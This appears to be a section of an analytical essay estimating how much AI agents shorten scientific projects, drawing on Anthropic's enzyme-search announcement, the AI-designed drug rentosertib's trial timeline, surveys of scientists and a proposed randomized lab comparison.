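In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, which is roughly ten years of work for one person at eight hours a day. If one agent could have done the same search alone, it would have needed more than two years.

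The search was quick partly because other people had already collected and sequenced the DNA. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes and test them in cells or test tubes, and 950 agents help much less with that work.

The history of CRISPR shows how long that stage can take, and why to be wary of the old figure. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show until 2007 that these help bacteria resist viruses. The decisive experiments, which need only bacteria and the viruses that infect them, took up very little of those 20 years. For much of that time few people were looking, and the databases held too little viral DNA to reveal the connection. Biologists who already suspect a CRISPR-like function can test for it much sooner.

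A dispute over who made the discovery first makes the 21 hours harder to interpret. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

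The dispute over credit matters to a forecaster because the 21 hours cover only the search. If people had already worked out where to look, the project's duration should include their time. If that preparation took a few months, a faster search would hardly shorten the project.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which thousands of agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents identified possible biological mechanisms, which scientists now have to test.

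### Rentosertib, a drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine proposed a protein as the drug's target and then designed molecules to block it. The company took about 18 months to find a target and choose a molecule, and its chemists made fewer than 80 molecules in that time.

The table compares the drug's progress with typical durations used in *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010), a paper from the drug company Eli Lilly. The drug's later stages began with the choice of molecule in February 2021, followed by the first healthy volunteer in the main safety trial in February 2022, the first patient in June 2023 and the first results in patients in November 2024.

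| Stage | Rentosertib (months) | Usual length (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule to develop | 18 | 54 | 3.0 |
| Preparing for human trials | 12 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Trial in healthy volunteers, and the wait for the next | 16 | 18 | 1.1 |
| First trial in patients | 17 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Total | 63 | 114 | 1.8 |

The time saved in finding a molecule is probably real. If anything, the table understates it, because the usual 54 months are counted from when the target is already known. Insilico also reports an average of 12 to 18 months for some 20 later candidates, so the saving wasn't limited to one lucky case. Preparing for human trials took as long as usual.

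The faster trial in patients is less impressive because it was small, with 71 participants in four groups, each treated for 12 weeks, while the usual figure also covers larger mid-stage trials. Treating each participant took less than three of the 17 months, so most of that stage went on finding patients, running the hospitals' part of the work and analysing the results. People still did most of this, though AI might shorten some of it.

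The results, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, were encouraging. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after treatment, while those on a placebo lost 20. But each group had only about 18 patients, so Insilico needs larger trials to establish that the drug works. Paul and colleagues allow 30 months for late-stage trials and 18 for submission and approval. If rentosertib takes that long, the whole project will last 111 months instead of 162, making it 1.46 times as fast. If the other stages took their usual time, the quicker search for a molecule would make the project only 1.29 times as fast, and finding the molecule instantly would make it 1.5 times as fast.

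These ratios are close to the 1.43 that the invented project reached when AI shortened only its design stage. They support using an old serial fraction when AI works inside the old plan. They are much weaker evidence about a plan that AI has redesigned, because rentosertib went through the same sequence of tests in animals, volunteers and patients as other drugs. Insilico didn't, for example, replace a slow clinical measure with a faster one that regulators would accept.

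### Growing backlogs of hypotheses

A survey suggests how common this pattern is across science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. This conclusion fits Google DeepMind's July report on validation.

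Seven hours is about 16 percent of a 45-hour week. If scientists spent all the saved time on the same kind of work, they could do about 1.18 times as much. That gain is small compared with those from the 21-hour search or the one-day formalisation, probably because most scientists use AI for part of their work and do the rest themselves.

A longer backlog doesn't necessarily delay anything. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and its scientists now think of 15 instead of ten, the backlog grows by five a year, but the laboratory still tests ten. Progress speeds up if the scientists can pick the best ten, and slows down if the extra ideas are poor and nobody can tell them from the good ones. Researchers at OpenAI complained about agents' judgement and "AI slop", but also said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for a later model. For the quarter of scientists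 whose backlog shrank, AI may have sped up testing or helped them discard weak ideas.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a November report on more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68 percent had used it to develop research ideas and 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who already use a tool are likely to think well of it. More ideas would also lengthen the backlog of untested ones if the pace of testing stayed the same.

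### Comparing matched projects

None of these cases pairs an AI-led project with a human-led one that had the same goal, budget and starting data. Rentosertib was compared with an industry average, METR used Anthropic's earlier years as its baseline, and nobody searched the same DNA databases without AI for the same length of time. Companies also announce successful projects rather than failed ones.

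A funder could run a better test by giving several laboratories the same goal, such as a catalyst that meets a set standard, and choosing at random which of them let AI plan the work. Each laboratory would record when every stage began and ended and what caused any waits. The funder would count failures and repeated experiments as well as successes. Some of the human teams could follow the AI's plan, to separate the effect of faster thinking from the effect of a better plan.

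This would work best for projects that take weeks or months. In a five-year comparison, developers would replace the AI many times, so the result would reflect a mixture of old and new systems. But short projects can't test what happens when AI redesigns a whole drug programme or power plant, because they don't include the longest waits. For long projects, companies could at least publish dated records of each stage as they go, including for projects they abandon.
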